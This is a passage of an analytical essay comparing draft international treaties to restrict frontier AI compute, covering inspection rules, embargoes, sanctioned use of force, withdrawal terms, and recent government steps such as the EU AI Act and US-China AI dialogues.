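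Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting who has power over AI, and they have a point. A council of two can act quickly, and no agreement on AI would work without both countries. In research on treaty effectiveness, smaller forums also tended to do better. But it would be wiser to give other parties at least a collective right to reject an amendment, because the council needs their cooperation to find hidden chips.

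Under this design, the head of the technical body could tighten a computing limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A temporary power like this would have made Wilson's experts more acceptable to governments. It would also be fast enough for AI, unlike his twice-yearly reviews.

The rule on challenge inspections is the draft's worst mistake. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their version on that system, but theirs requires the consensus of the Executive Council. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, where a secret project would matter most. Other governments would still have their own intelligence agencies, but the treaty would give them no right to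 investigate what those agencies found. The council should adopt the chemical rule, or at least take away a government's vote on inspections of its own territory.

Taiwan poses a problem that none of the early drafters had to consider. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China claims it. The proposed solution follows an existing agreement between Taiwan, the United States and international inspectors, which lets the inspectors into Taiwan's nuclear plants.

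### States that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China halted too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The draft therefore has to deal with countries that don't join, which Wilson's treaty did not.

The main tool is an embargo, under which members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, and it should work better for chips than an embargo on DNA synthesisers would for viruses, because so few countries can make chips. However, it needs both great powers, because China already has its own chip industry and could supply other non-members if it stayed out. Countries that joined could keep buying chips and using them under supervision, which gives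 them a good reason to join.

Miotti's treaty has no such embargo, and its condition for taking effect is weak. It would enter into force 60 days after the second country ratified it. Two small states with no AI industry could bring it into force, and it would then bind only them. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A compute treaty could set the same threshold for chips, which would be met as soon as the United States joined.

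The MIRI draft permits "Protective Actions" if an embargo and sanctions fail. A party with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It may act only as a last resort, and must do no more than necessary, explain itself publicly and stop once the danger has passed. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

Hughes had also allowed for military force in 2007, but he did not write it into a treaty text. Scher and colleagues think that openly allowing force deters cheating and makes misuse less likely. They rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies if "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a company training a large model falls far short of that. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined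 it, and the Charter's rules prevail over any conflicting agreement.

The precedents in their notes include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states carry out such attacks, but not that the attacks are lawful.

The clause also applies between members. If the United States believed that a Chinese data centre was breaking the rules and China vetoed an inspection, the next step under the draft could be an attack that China had promised in advance not to treat as provocation. No nuclear power is likely to keep that promise. Changing the inspection rule would remove much of this danger by giving the two governments another way to settle suspicions.

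### How the restrictions would end

A ban written before anyone has demonstrated the hazard needs a way to end if the hazard turns out to be manageable. The early proposals said little about how a ban would end. Miotti would let the future agency lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build and use human-level AI safely. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending restrictions, including years of success in research on making AI systems do what people intend.

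Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. None sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty, and they mainly deal with a single state that wants to leave.

Finke proposes a limit for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. This is sensible, because governments can accept a date more easily than a standard that scientists might never agree has been met. But he recognises that developers could use the wait to prepare for a rush. He also considers leaving the decision to an expert council, but sees that governments may fear being bound by experts who worry more, or less, than they do. Wilson's body of experts faced the same problem.

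He recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing. Builders have completed a large data centre in about that time, so members would have a chance to stay ahead of an outsider who was catching up. Miotti chose six months.

Four months' notice of withdrawal is too short for the states that remain, though it may suit the one that leaves. A government that withdrew would already have its chips and could start training on the day the notice ended. The Montreal Protocol's one-year notice period would be safer for the others, perhaps with an exception that let all members lift the limits together if an outsider came close.

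### What the later drafters reinvented

Llerena (2023) describes *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* as "among the first" articles to propose objectives for a global regime focused on human-level AI. But Hughes had called for international control of such machines in 2007, and Wilson had included them in a proposed treaty in 2013. Llerena's claim is fair only if "focused" excludes proposals that also covered viruses and nanotechnology.

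The compute-cap drafts don't mention the early proposals either. Miotti's reference list includes nothing by Wilson, Howard or Abbott, and apart from two older treaties its earliest entry is a blog post from 2015. None of the 87 entries in Scher and colleagues' main list is by any of the three. That list does include an early paper on AI, *Racing to the Precipice*, which models competing AI teams and to which Shulman contributed.

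Much of the content of the later drafts was already in the earlier proposals. Wilson had proposed a register, inspections and control of publication, and Howard a complete ban with its own organisation. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual version of their plan that starts with openness and confidence-building and adds restrictions later, which is close to Abbott's method. Both generations of drafters borrowed from the treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, which probably explains the resemblance.

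Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. Wilson had already shown why that category does not fit scientists who make heritable changes to humans. The same objection applies to an AI researcher who hopes to cure diseases, so states would need to amend the law to include such researchers.

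Miotti also leaves the verification agency to later talks in "good faith". That arrangement is risky, given the long failure to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, which several early writers had described.

The new ideas in the later drafts depend on the technology. Nobody in 2013 could have based a treaty on counting chips, because the important work did not yet need many of them. The presumption about unauthorised training and the list of approved methods are also new, although a drafter could use both for engineered viruses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* admits that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". The early lawyers knew treaties well but made avoidable mistakes about the science.

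### What governments have agreed

Meyer's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) quotes a UN advisory body that found a "global governance deficit" on AI, with hundreds of guides and principles but few binding rules. The treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which states negotiated for about two years. It opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). Countries outside the Council may also join, according to GPPi, a Berlin research institute. The convention takes effect after five states, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

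The convention is binding, but it deals with human rights rather than global catastrophes. Its parties must make sure, for example, that a government agency respects human rights when it uses AI to decide who gets a benefit. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. It sets no computing threshold and has no inspectors. It also leaves out most research on systems not yet in use, so a project to build superintelligence could comply with it until the system was released.

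The European Union has adopted a binding threshold in its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model creates "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap in the two drafts. Models above the threshold are not banned, but their developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act is the best evidence that governments will write a computing threshold into law, although the European Union already had strong common institutions.

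In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is the kind of official scientific body that Abbott and his colleagues admired in climate policy. The United States took part in the climate panel, but the Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. The AI panel covers only non-military uses.

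The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that governments negotiate a single framework instrument with annexes, instead of having the Dialogue produce another declaration of principles. This is again very close to Abbott's proposal. One reason it gives is that computing, data and skilled people are concentrated in a few places. That concentration makes chips easier to monitor, but it also gives countries without them a reason to want more from a treaty than safety.

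The United States and China, the two governments that the MIRI draft puts in charge, took the most relevant step in September 2026. After President Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

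ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the two countries' talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council calling them an "AI Dialogue". President Trump prefers "Super Intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the American text does not show that the two countries have agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability, which is what treaty drafters mean by superintelligence. Any later agreement will need to define the term.

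Governments have taken up at least one treaty drafter's idea, the hotline for AI emergencies that Miotti proposed in 2023, though they may not have got it from him. A hotline needs no inspectors, and neither side loses any advantage by setting one up. Its value depends on how quickly a government learns of an incident, and OpenAI needed days to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A domestic law requiring immediate reports of such incidents would make the hotline much more useful.

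The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. He expected the two countries' AI dialogue to advance at a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18 and 19 November. They would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. Abbott wanted states to start with shared testing methods, because governments that measure a danger in the same way can later agree on a limit. But Bessent also said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

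The US government has also preferred voluntary promises at home. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord binds no other state, and nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor would still reduce the conflict of interest that Wilson saw at CERN, provided the company cannot choose an auditor who depends on its business.
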